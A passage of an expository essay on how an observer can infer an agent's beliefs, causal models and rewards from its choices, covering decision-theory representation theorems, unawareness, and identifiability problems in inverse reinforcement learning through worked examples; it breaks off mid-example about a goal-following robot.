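The proof of the theorem uses the same step. It first derives a number for each action in each state, then picks any positive probabilities for the states and divides each number by its state's probability to get a utility. This freedom to trade probabilities against utilities made Dana's beliefs about her health impossible to infer. Here it no longer departs from the theory, because an observer who is free to construct the outcomes can turn any state-dependent utility into an ordinary utility over more finely described outcomes. Blume and colleagues conclude that beliefs and desires can be meaningfully separated in this setting only if something outside the theory justifies the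 chosen outcomes.

The observer can provide such a justification by taking the outcomes to be sums of money and assuming that the agent values them equally in every state. But the states constructed in the theorem may then be ones the agent has no words for. Suppose someone prefers $50,000 to 100 Google shares, prefers the shares to nothing, and uses no tests. Each action must lead to one of the given sums in each state, so there must be one state in which the shares are worth $50,000 and another in which they are worth nothing. We could call these "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment". Someone who does think in those terms could have the same representation, so the constructed states don't show which distinctions a person has in mind.

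The observer still has to supply the tests. If Clara's observer has never thought of the theatre closing, no program will include a test for it, and Clara's ranking of programs about the election can still satisfy cancellation. The observer now has to specify sentences instead of states. This is progress when the agent can tell us which sentences it uses, but a bacterium can't, so the observer would have to write its tests.

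### Inferring states from menus

Economists have another way to derive states, which doesn't require the agent to describe anything. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices between sets of options from which the agent will later pick one. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) illustrates the idea with someone who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner.

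Let's call her Erin. She is booking a table months ahead at a restaurant that serves only salad, only steak, or both. If she knew which dish she would want, a restaurant serving that dish alone would be as good as one serving both. So if she strictly prefers to have both on the menu, she must think there are at least two ways she might feel that evening. Kreps showed that under mild axioms, an agent values a menu $x$ as if by

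$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s),$$

where $U(b,s)$ is the value of dish $b$ in subjective state $s$. A subjective state here is just a way the agent might later rank the dishes. The observer derives these states from the choices and only has to know what is on the menus.

#### When two sets of states fit

Kreps's states are not unique. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider an agent who always prefers a longer menu. Suppose the dishes are salad, steak and fish. Erin may expect to have one favourite, worth 2, and to be indifferent between the other two, worth 1 each, with any of the three dishes as the possible favourite. Or she may expect one of three strict rankings, with values of 2, 1 and 0:

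- salad, then fish, then steak
- steak, then salad, then fish
- fish, then steak, then salad

Menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. She therefore prefers longer menus under both, although the two explanations have no state in common.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. One menu offers salad and a "surprise" that is equally likely to be steak or fish. A second menu adds another surprise that is equally likely to be salad or steak. Under the first explanation, the new item adds no value for Erin, because in every state something already on the menu is at least as good. Under the second, she would want it whenever she ranks steak first and salad second, so the value of the menu rises from 4.5 to 5. Her choice between the two menus distinguishes the two explanations.

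More generally, Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of subjective states is unique if the agent's later choices between lotteries will follow expected utility theory. Without that restriction, other sets of states would fit too. A correction, written with Todd Sarver, strengthened two of the original axioms.

#### Why the probabilities are still missing

Suppose Erin is indifferent between the steak-only restaurant and a gamble that gives her a one in three chance of the salad-only restaurant and a two in three chance of the one that serves both. Losing the option of steak is then, on average, three times as bad for her as losing the option of salad. She may think she is three times as likely to want steak as salad, or she may think the two equally likely but expect to mind three times as much if she wants steak and can't have it. This is the same problem as Dana's. Savage could separate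 probability from utility by assuming that tastes stay the same in every state, but Erin values having both options only because her tastes might change.

Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, adds facts outside the agent, such as the weather, on which the menu can depend. Suppose Erin's loss from having salad removed from the menu is 1.6 times as large on a hot day as on a cold one, and her loss from having steak removed is 0.4 times as large. If the weather affects how likely each craving is but not how strong it would be, we get the same two equations as for the archer's careful and hasty shots, so she must expect to want salad with probability 0.8 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold one. A theorem in the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), takes the agent's beliefs about the outside fact as given. The observer must also assume that heat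 doesn't make a craving for salad stronger, which seems doubtful to me.

Ahn and Sarver also watch what the agent later picks from the menu. If Erin orders steak on half of her evenings at the restaurant serving both, they set her probability of wanting it to one half, and conclude that she minds losing steak three times as much. Only one probability and one set of utilities fit both kinds of data. The observer can also find possibilities she overlooked. If she never saw any benefit in having fish on the menu but sometimes orders it, and not just to break a tie, she failed to foresee wanting it.

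But this method in effect assumes rational expectations about one's own tastes, so it can attribute the wrong belief to Erin. Suppose she expected to want steak on three evenings out of four and cares equally about both cravings, but she actually wants it only half the time. Ahn and Sarver's axioms linking the two stages concern only whether she ever picks a dish that she valued having on the menu, not how often. Her choices satisfy them, and the observer concludes that she expected to want steak half the time and cares more about steak.

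The states can also be hard to interpret. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that an agent may value flexibility because her tastes are uncertain or because she expects to learn something about the world before choosing. Erin may want salad on the menu in case she feels like it, or in case the steak turns out not to be fresh. Both reasons produce the same subjective states, but telling her the kitchen is excellent would affect only the second. Similarly, an agent who prefers a smaller menu may fear temptation or, as in the paper's own model, fear that someone will later judge her choice with hindsight.

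From the agent's choices among menus, the observer can therefore recover only those parts of its world-model that affect how it will rank the items on them. If heat and a headache would both make Erin want salad, they count as one state. The observer must also know what Erin thinks the items are, and that she expects to be free to choose between them. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether an agent who behaves this way really foresees the possibilities that the theory attributes to it.

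### Inferring what the agent thinks causes what

So far the observer has tried to infer the agent's states, but the umbrella example also depended on what the person thought an umbrella does. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how an observer could infer such causal beliefs from preferences over interventions, which are actions that set a variable to a chosen value.

They describe the agent's beliefs with a causal model. Some variables depend only on factors outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the rest. Take a central banker, Hana, whose model includes the interest rate and unemployment, with world trade as an outside factor. The observer asks her to compare two interventions:

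1. Raise the interest rate.
2. Raise the interest rate and also make unemployment high.

Suppose Hana dislikes unemployment and can choose between raising the interest rate and raising it while also setting unemployment high. If she is indifferent, she must think that raising the rate would lead to high unemployment anyway. If she prefers only raising the rate, she thinks unemployment would stay low. The observer can make both options conditional on world trade growing to see whether she thinks the effect depends on trade. To test whether she thinks unemployment affects the interest rate, the observer can ask whether she cares if someone who sets unemployment also fixes the rate at its current level.

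Halpern and Piermont combine the cancellation axiom with axioms about interventions. For example, setting a variable to the value it already has must change nothing else, and causes can't run in a circle. They derive a causal model, a probability for each combination of outside factors, and a utility from a ranking that satisfies these axioms. They also require the agent to be certain of the model's equations. If Hana isn't sure whether interest rates affect unemployment, the observer has to include an outside factor that settles the question.

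#### What her preferences leave open

The test fails if Hana doesn't care about unemployment, because she will then be indifferent between the two interventions whatever she thinks the rate does. To guarantee a unique causal model, Halpern and Piermont require that after any intervention, each remaining variable has only one value that the agent is indifferent to also setting. This has to hold even when the intervention fixes all the other variables, so the agent must care about each variable for its own sake, which few people do. Someone may care about unemployment only because it loses votes, and be indifferent to it once the votes are fixed.

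Even when the causal model is unique, the probability and utility are not. Utility in this theory depends on every variable, including the outside factors. We can therefore lower the probability Hana assigns to growing world trade and scale up her utilities for the cases where it grows, as we did with Dana's sickness, without changing her choices. An observer could learn what Hana thinks interest rates do when trade is growing without learning how likely she thinks trade is to grow.

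I think this is the most useful of these results for someone trying to infer a world-model, because it recovers beliefs about consequences without first separating probability from utility. But the observer still has to supply the variables, and many of the interventions, such as setting the unemployment rate to a particular level, are as impossible to offer Hana as Savage's acts.

#### Using choices people actually face

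In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) judge that Halpern and Piermont's method and a related one by Pablo Schenone need too many choices to be practical. They compare both with a 2025 theory by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen, in which the agent controls only one variable and cares about only one. For example, an employee may control only their effort and care only about their pay.

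Ellis and Thysen assume that the agent learns from data by fitting a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose the observer knows the utility, the agent's choices vary randomly in a particular way, and any two causes of the same effect are connected in the graph. The observer can then infer from the choices the shortest causal paths from the action to the outcome, and which variables the agent thinks influence both the action and something else. The observer can't distinguish between graphs that agree on these points, because they predict the same choices. Ellis and Thysen also treat the harder case in which the observer doesn't know the utility. The main weakness, according to Ambuehl and colleagues, is the assumption that people make no mistakes when they fit a model to data.

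Ambuehl and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which Ambuehl and Huang tested whether people's beliefs fit causal graphs. After 100 rounds of experience with three yes-or-no variables, participants gave probabilities for what would happen under each intervention. Their answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of causal graphs than random answers would be, although much of the variation remained unexplained. These probabilities also predicted the participants' choices well, but the arrows they drew between the variables predicted neither their choices nor their probabilities. So causal graphs may describe people's beliefs reasonably well even if people can't draw their own graph. But Ambuehl and Huang obtained these beliefs by asking, so the experiment doesn't show that an observer could have inferred them from choices.

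### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent's world-model may also lack a possibility. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) observes that decision theory doesn't explain how people decide what is possible. If their list of states is too short, they will wrongly dismiss some options as never worth choosing. For instance, a driver who has never thought of a breakdown will see no benefit in paying for roadside cover. If the list is too long, they will keep options that they could have ruled out. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a state is possible with a degree between 0 and 1. This may help the person making the decision, but an observer would have to infer those degrees too.

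A driver who has never considered breakdowns will refuse roadside cover, and so will one who has considered them and thinks they are impossible. Their choices may differ once someone mentions breakdowns, because the first driver may then take them seriously. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to see how their choices change when they learn of a new possibility.

The standard way to describe such a change is reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities the same when new ones appear (*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, 2025). Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and dry weather 0.4, and then learns that it might hail. If they give hail 0.1, the others fall to 0.54 and 0.36, still a ratio of three to two. An observer who accepts this rule can carry over what they knew about the old possibilities' relative likelihoods, but has to find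 out the probability of the new one.

The rule also involves an assumption about utilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that one of the rule's key axioms keeps attitudes to risk unchanged as awareness grows. The paper also objects that other people may reveal new possibilities for strategic reasons. If a car dealer suddenly mentions that gearboxes can fail, a buyer may reasonably wonder why and change their mind about many other things too.

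Some agents suspect that they have missed something without knowing what. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who learns about causes by experimenting and thinks she might find evidence that none of her causal models can explain. She can't describe what she would then believe, but she can guess how likely such a discovery is and how valuable it would be. These guesses affect how much she explores. An observer who sees her explore more than her models justify can't tell from this alone whether she thinks such a discovery is likely, expects it to be very valuable, or simply enjoys experimenting.

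In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that, under certain axioms, an ordinary set of states can't represent someone who is unaware of something. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, avoids this result by using partial states and slightly weakening one of the axioms. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) instead starts from language, as Blume and colleagues do, to represent people who are aware of different things. These models let an observer describe an agent whose list of possibilities is shorter than the observer's. They help less when the agent has thought of something the observer hasn't, as Clara had with the theatre.

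An observer who does suspect that Clara is worried about the theatre closing could offer her a ticket that pays if it closes. But if she had never considered this, the offer might give her the idea. The observer would then learn what Clara believes after the offer, which may differ from the beliefs behind her earlier choices. Ambuehl and colleagues see the same risk in asking people about every possible causal link, since people may then notice links they would otherwise have ignored.

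## Choices over time when beliefs about consequences are unknown

An agent that acts day after day gives the observer much more data than one that makes a single choice, but each action also affects the situation the agent will face next, and the agent chooses according to its own beliefs about those effects. Econometricians call this problem dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists call their methods for it inverse reinforcement learning, and often use them to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

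### A model of repeated choice

Felix lives in a cabin with a heater. Each morning the room is in one of two states, warm or cold, and Felix takes one of two actions, pressing the heater's button or leaving it alone. His policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An observer who watches for long enough can learn this policy exactly by counting how often he presses the button on warm mornings and on cold ones.

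Three things explain the policy. The reward $r(s,a)$ is what Felix gets today from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\beta$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, says how much a reward tomorrow counts compared with one today. His transition beliefs $p(s'|s,a)$ are the probabilities he gives to each state $s'$ tomorrow if he takes action $a$ in state $s$ today. Together they determine a value for each action and each state:

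$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The first equation says that an action is worth its reward today plus the discounted value of wherever Felix expects it to lead. The second says that a state is worth about as much as the best action in it, with a small bonus if other actions are nearly as good. This pair is a version of the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Felix then chooses by the softmax rule,

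$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},$$

which makes better actions more likely without ruling out worse ones. Economists usually read the randomness as passing moods and circumstances that Felix knows about and the observer doesn't. In machine learning it is more often a feature of the agent itself. The formula is the same either way.

Suppose a warm day is worth 10 more to Felix than a cold one, he doesn't mind pressing the button, and $\beta$ is 0.9. He thinks the room will be warm tomorrow with probability 0.8 if he presses the button and 0.2 if he leaves it alone. Because he thinks these probabilities don't depend on whether the room is warm today, being in the warm state is worth exactly 10 more to him than being in the cold one. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, so we can set the value of the cold state at 0. The chance of a warm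 room then adds $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2$ to the value of pressing and $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$ to the value of leaving the button alone. The difference is 5.4, so the softmax rule implies that Felix presses on 99.5% of mornings.

The observer learns the probability of pressing when the room is warm and the probability when it is cold. These two numbers depend on nine others: the discount factor, four rewards (one for each action in each state) and four transition beliefs (the probability of a warm room tomorrow after each action in each state).

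### Any transition beliefs can fit

The observer can pick any transition beliefs and still find rewards that explain every choice, so the ambiguity is greater than the count alone would imply.

Suppose Felix's actual rewards and beliefs give the values $Q$ and $V$. Take any other transition probabilities $p'$, however far they are from what he believes, and define

$$r'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta\sum_{s'} p'(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

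Now imagine a second agent with rewards $r'$ and beliefs $p'$. If this agent values the states at $V$, it values each action at

$$r'(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p'(s'|s,a)\,V(s') = Q(s,a),$$

because the term we subtracted comes straight back. These action values in turn give the state values $V$, as they did for Felix. So $Q$ and $V$ solve the second agent's equations as well as his. With a discount factor below 1 the equations have only one solution, so these must be the second agent's values. The softmax rule uses nothing but $Q$ and $V$, and the second agent therefore makes the same choices as Felix with the same probabilities in every state.

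Suppose the observer has looked at the heater and thinks the button is disconnected, so that the room will be warm with probability 0.2 whatever Felix does. The observer must then explain why he keeps pressing it:

| | Felix | The observer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that pressing leads to a warm room | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Discounted value of what pressing leads to | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Liking for the button itself | 0 | 5.4 |
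| Total in favour of pressing | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The observer has invented a liking for the button and valued it at 5.4, more than half the value of a warm day. Felix's behaviour is consistent with this whether or not the heater works.

The derivation extends a theorem from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The theorem states that if the transition probabilities are known, then for any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy. The proof works for any transition probabilities, so it also applies when an observer assumes the wrong ones.

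The observer is equally free to choose the discount factor. An observer who thinks Felix cares nothing about tomorrow will also conclude that he gets a utility of 5.4 from pressing the button itself. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit Manski with the general point that for any model of a forward-looking agent, some model of a short-sighted agent predicts the same choices. According to Cao and colleagues, many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a short-sighted agent.

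The observer could assume that Felix's rewards depend only on the temperature, not on pressing the button itself. This limits which beliefs fit his behaviour. If Felix thought the button did nothing, he would press it half the time, and he doesn't, so the observer must conclude that he believes it has an effect. But suppose the observer thinks Felix believes that pressing raises the chance of a warm room from 0.2 to 0.3. For pressing to have an advantage of 5.4, a warm day must then be worth 60 more to him than a cold one, because $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 60 = 5.4$. The observer would be right that Felix wants warmth but would overestimate how much he values it by a factor of six.

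### Reward shaping

Even an observer who knows exactly what Felix believes can't recover his rewards from his policy alone. Choose any number $h(s)$ for each state, and change the rewards to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

Computer scientists call this reward shaping. It raises the agent's reward in advance for the state it expects to reach, then lowers the reward on arrival. The two changes cancel once the second is discounted, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. Rawat and Rust note that, for fixed beliefs and a fixed discount factor, every reward function that fits a given policy is related to the true one in this way.

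If we set $h$ equal to $V$, the shaped reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Under this reward, Felix is indifferent to the temperature and enjoys pressing the button by 5.4. This is the same false liking as before, although the observer now has the right transition beliefs.

These accounts make the same predictions only while the circumstances stay the same. Suppose the landlord disconnects the button and convinces Felix that he has. Felix then has no reason to prefer pressing and does so half the time, but an observer who thinks he enjoys pressing still predicts that he will press on 99.5% of mornings. The reward given in advance no longer matches the amount subtracted on arrival, because the observer calculated it from the old probabilities. If the observer had instead made that reward depend on the state Felix actually reached, it would have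 adjusted to the change and the prediction would have been right. But Felix's choices before the change give the observer no reason to write the reward that way.

Rawat and Rust describe how this mistake affects a learning system. In a 2018 experiment, Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with a method whose inferred reward depends on the training conditions. The ant failed completely when two of its legs were disabled. It developed a new crawling gait when trained with a method that learns a separate shaping term and removes it from the reward. That method's guarantee holds only if actions have no random effects and rewards depend only on the state. A self-driving car could fail in a similar way if its designers infer rewards from city traffic and then send it into the countryside, where other drivers behave differently.

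### How large the error can be

For an observer with the wrong transition beliefs, we can write the error down exactly. Subtracting the true reward from the inferred one gives

$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = \beta\sum_{s'}\bigl(p(s'|s,a) - p'(s'|s,a)\bigr)\,V(s').$$

The error is small if the two sets of probabilities are close and the states they disagree about are similar in value. But a state's value adds up all future rewards, so it can be much larger than the reward for a single day. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.99 and an action leads permanently to one of two places, one of which gives a reward of 1 every day and the other nothing. The better place is worth 100 more. If the agent gives it a probability of 0.51 and the observer assumes 0.50, the error is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.99$, almost as much as the reward for a day in the better place.

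Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of sensitivity in general, asking whether a slight error in the account of how an agent turns rewards into behaviour can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. For each standard account, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far the agent's actual policy can depart from it before the inferred reward goes wrong. They think no observer will ever have a completely accurate account of a person, so an inference that tolerates no errors would be of little use. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that an inaccurate account can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the account improves.

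Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on an action's actual outcome, which reveals another way for small errors to grow. For example, a lever might lead to either a win or a loss, where the agent thinks a win has probability 0.51 and the observer assumes 0.50. The agent is indifferent about pulling the lever, so the observer concludes that the win and the loss are equally large. The observer can't tell how large from the agent's choices, because any two equal amounts cancel at a probability of 0.50. If the observer settles on 1,000 for each, an agent with those rewards and a belief of 0.51 would value the lever at $510 - 490 = 20$. At a million each, the value would be 20,000. So however close the observer's probabilities are to the agent's, some of the rewards that fit the agent's choices are badly wrong. This is a worst case, and an observer who prefers modest rewards will usually do better.

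The observer can also be wrong about how the agent discounts future rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) considers people who divide a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor. For example, buying a gym membership might have a reward of $-1$, exercising one step later a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step after that a reward of $30$. Before buying, the plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so they buy the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they don't exercise. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor may well conclude that they like owning gym memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount this way doesn't, in general, contain enough information to identify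 the best policy for them.

### Assuming that the agent is right

Under rational expectations, the observer estimates the real transition probabilities from data and assumes the agent believes them. In 1994 John Rust showed that even with this assumption the reward function is generally not identified, and Magnac and Thesmar later worked out exactly what else the observer must assume. If the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the present reward and future value of one reference action, the observed choices determine all the remaining rewards. But for almost any way of fixing these quantities, some set of rewards will fit the observed choices.

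Magnac and Thesmar call their version of the assumption "perfect expectations" and admit that it is strong. In their model, it implies that people know about economy-wide shocks in advance. They also ask how an agent could have come to hold correct beliefs. An agent that always takes the action it thinks best never sees what the other actions would have led to, so experience can't explain why its beliefs about them would be correct. They answer that people in the same situation act differently, for reasons of their own, and that each can learn by watching the others.

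The case of Felix, who lives alone, shows which beliefs we can expect experience to correct. If the button is dead and the room is warm only two mornings in ten, he will soon find out, because he expects eight. But if the room would be warm eight mornings in ten even without the button, pressing it will seem to work just as he expects. He leaves the button alone only about once in 220 mornings, so he could go on pressing it for years. Inferring an agent's reasons depends on its expectations about both its usual actions and the alternatives, and I think rational expectations are much less plausible for the alternatives.

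Some newer methods work directly from records of which state followed which action, without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat what actually followed each action as what the agent expected to follow.

### An action with a known reward

The observer can rule out shaping by using an anchor action, an action whose reward the observer already knows in every state. Suppose the observer knows that leaving the button alone gives Felix nothing except the day's temperature, and that a warm day is worth 10 more than a cold one. With the right transition beliefs, the observer can then work out the values of both states and the reward for pressing. That reward is the same as for leaving, so Felix has no special liking for the button.

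In practice, researchers often set the anchor's reward to zero in every state. If the observer does this for leaving the button alone, they will wrongly infer that Felix doesn't care about the temperature and likes pressing by 5.4. The model still fits his behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the fit. An observer who has the right anchor but thinks the button is dead will also wrongly infer a liking of 5.4, because an anchor provides information about rewards and can't correct a mistake about beliefs.

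Some anchors are easier to accept than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read fiction in instalments, in which the researchers assume that someone who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. That seems reasonable. A model of American farmers' land use made more doubtful assumptions, setting some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, tested those assumptions by using farmland resale prices to measure how much farmers valued being in each state of the model, and rejected them. The test itself relies on assumptions about the land market.

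### Watching the agent in two environments

Cao and colleagues propose observing policies for the same reward function under two sets of transition probabilities. If the two sets differ enough, either no reward function fits both policies or exactly one does, up to an added constant. Observing policies under two discount factors can also be enough to identify the rewards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for this when two agents share an environment and a reward function but discount the future differently.

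Suppose Felix moves to a second cabin, where he correctly believes that the button raises the chance of a warm room from 0.2 to only 0.5. He now presses on 93.7% of mornings, which by the softmax rule corresponds to an advantage of 2.7 instead of 5.4. Let $w$ be how much more a warm day is worth to him than a cold one, and $b$ his liking for the button. The observer has

$$b + 0.9 \times 0.6\,w = 5.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b + 0.9 \times 0.3\,w = 2.7,$$

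and the only solution is $w = 10$ and $b = 0$. The second cabin has separated his liking for the button from his liking for warmth.

To write these equations, the observer had to know what Felix thinks the button does in each cabin. Suppose Felix hasn't noticed that the second heater is weaker, but the observer assumes he has. Felix presses as often in the second cabin as in the first, so both equations have 5.4 on the right. The solution is now $w = 0$ and $b = 5.4$, and the observer concludes that Felix enjoys pressing buttons and doesn't mind the cold. With only one cabin, the observer at least knew that several explanations were possible, but adding the second produces a single wrong answer.

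Observing Felix in more cabins would sometimes reveal the mistake. If no values of $w$ and $b$ fit his behaviour in three cabins, the observer knows that something in the account is wrong. But if he consistently believes that buttons are twice as effective as they are, the equations will agree in every cabin and the observer will conclude that warmth is worth twice as much to him as it is. Adding cabins can't solve the problem in general, because each one adds two observed numbers, the probabilities of pressing in the two states, but four unknown transition beliefs.

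*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) goes further and lets the observer design the environments, like a psychologist building mazes for a mouse. It distinguishes rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment, such as the same rewards in different units, from rewards that lead to the same behaviour only in the environments tried so far. An observer who can choose any transition probabilities can eliminate the second kind of ambiguity with a small number of experiments. This result assumes that the mouse behaves optimally in each maze. But a mouse in an unfamiliar maze has to learn where the passages lead, and until then its route depends on what it expects to find. Testing it in many mazes gives it less time to learn each one.

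#### The last morning

An observer can also learn about an agent's rewards from how its behaviour changes as a deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that these changes can be enough to identify the rewards if the rewards stay the same from day to day and the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent. They again assume the transition probabilities are known, but part of the method works without that knowledge.

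Suppose Felix leaves the first cabin for good tomorrow and doesn't care whether the next tenant is cold. On his last morning, he doesn't care what the button will do, so his choice depends only on whether he likes pressing it. If he presses it with probability one half, $b$ is 0. The observer can learn this without knowing Felix's transition beliefs, but does have to know that Felix thinks it is his last morning.

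This eliminates the invented liking for the button. The rest of the problem remains, because his choices on earlier mornings reveal only that

$$0.9 \times (\text{how much he thinks the button helps}) \times w = 5.4.$$

Felix may care moderately about warmth and trust the button, or care a lot about warmth and have little trust in the button. Some methods estimate both the caring and the trust together, but they need further assumptions.

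### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't identify an agent's rewards may still be able to predict what it will do. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this is possible, and give a test that applies to almost any change researchers want to study. They assume that people's beliefs match the transition probabilities in the data.

One example comes from Rust's study of when to replace bus engines. Adding a known sum to the cost of every replacement has the same predicted effect under every reward function that fits the data, but raising the cost by 10% does not. The reward functions that fit differ only by reward shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour whatever else we add to the rewards. If we multiply the reward for one action by 1.1, however, we also multiply its shaping terms, and they no longer cancel. Removing an option leaves the shaping terms intact, so the observer can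 predict its effect too, but changing the transition probabilities generally stops the terms from cancelling.

In the unsafe cases, predictions can be badly wrong. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate firms that enter and leave a market. To estimate such a model, researchers often assume that one of the costs or payoffs is zero. If they set the fixed costs of staying in business to zero, they overestimate profits, and must then overestimate the cost of entry and the value of selling up to match the firms' behaviour. The estimated model fits the data perfectly but exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs, because in the model it becomes profitable to enter and leave repeatedly. If the researchers instead set the value of selling up to zero, the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

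In the study of American farmers, the model with zero switching costs and the model based on land prices give the same prediction of how land use would respond to a lasting change in the returns from crops. But they predict opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is roughly what a tax on fertiliser would cause. Even an observer who can predict behaviour may not be able to say how much better or worse off people would be.

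This is a good reply to the claim that an observer must know an agent's goals to predict anything new. It doesn't hold for an observer who is wrong about the agent's beliefs, because the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour are then no longer shaped versions of the true ones. Suppose the landlord offers Felix a payment worth 2 for every warm day. Kalouptsidi and colleagues count a known addition to rewards like this one among the safe changes. Felix's advantage from pressing the button rises from 5.4 to 6.48, because he thinks the button makes warm days more likely. An observer who thinks the button does nothing, and that Felix knows this, predicts no change.

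The observer can still predict the effect of a payment that doesn't change the future. If the landlord offers Felix 2 to leave the button alone this morning only, the advantage of pressing falls to 3.4 on either account, and the probability that he presses is 0.97. The values of tomorrow's states haven't changed, so the observer doesn't need to know how likely Felix thinks those states are.

An observer who can't identify a quantity may still be able to put limits on it. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to calculate the narrowest limits that the data and the researcher's assumptions allow, both for rewards and for predictions. We can similarly use limits on Felix's beliefs to put limits on how much he values a warm day. Suppose his last morning has shown that he doesn't care about the button itself,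 and the observer knows that he discounts by 0.9 and thinks the room has a 0.2 chance of being warm if he leaves the button alone. If the observer is also confident that Felix thinks the button has between a 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of working, then a warm day is worth between 8.6 and 15 more to him than a cold one.

If the observer knows neither of these probabilities, there is no upper limit, but there is still a lower one, because the button can't change the probability of a warm room by more than 1. Either a warm day is worth at least 6 more to Felix than a cold one, or he thinks the button cools the room and a cold day is worth at least 6 more to him than a warm one.

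## Recovering the agent's beliefs when its goals are known

An observer who knows what Felix wants can use his choices to infer what he believes. Suppose the observer knows Felix's rewards and discount factor, and knows that Felix thinks today's temperature has no effect on tomorrow's. Felix's advantage from pressing the heater's button is 5.4. This must equal $0.9 \times 10$ times the amount by which he thinks the button raises the chance of a warm room, so he must think it raises that chance by 0.6.

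Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, place this kind of inference beside two more familiar ones. Each starts from two of the three things involved and works out the third:

| Given | Worked out | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| world-model and goal | policy | planning |
| policy and world-model | goal | inverse reinforcement learning |
| policy and goal | world-model | none yet |

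A single case rarely settles the answer in either of the last two rows. Felix would make the same choices whether he thought the button raised the chance of warmth from 0.2 to 0.8 or from 0.4 to 1. Amin and Singh's observer reduced the ambiguity about rewards by putting one agent with fixed goals into many environments. An observer who wants to learn about the agent's world-model can instead keep the environment fixed and give the agent many goals.

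### Agents that accept new goals

Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue whatever goal someone gives them, like a robot that follows instructions. Such an agent's policy specifies an action for each combination of goal and history. The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The observer can combine these into ordered sequences, and can join several sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

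The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can see which state it is in. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other.

The main assumption is that the agent is competent. For every goal up to some depth, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any policy could achieve. Richens and colleagues call $\delta$ the failure rate. If $\delta$ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. This condition is a form of regret bound. It concerns success in the real environment and requires no axioms about preferences.

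### Finding one probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 35% of attempts. The observer can't look inside the robot but can give it goals and see its first move. The observer picks a number $k$ and tells the robot to do one of two things:

- raise its left arm, then try the door 20 times and have it open at most $k$ times
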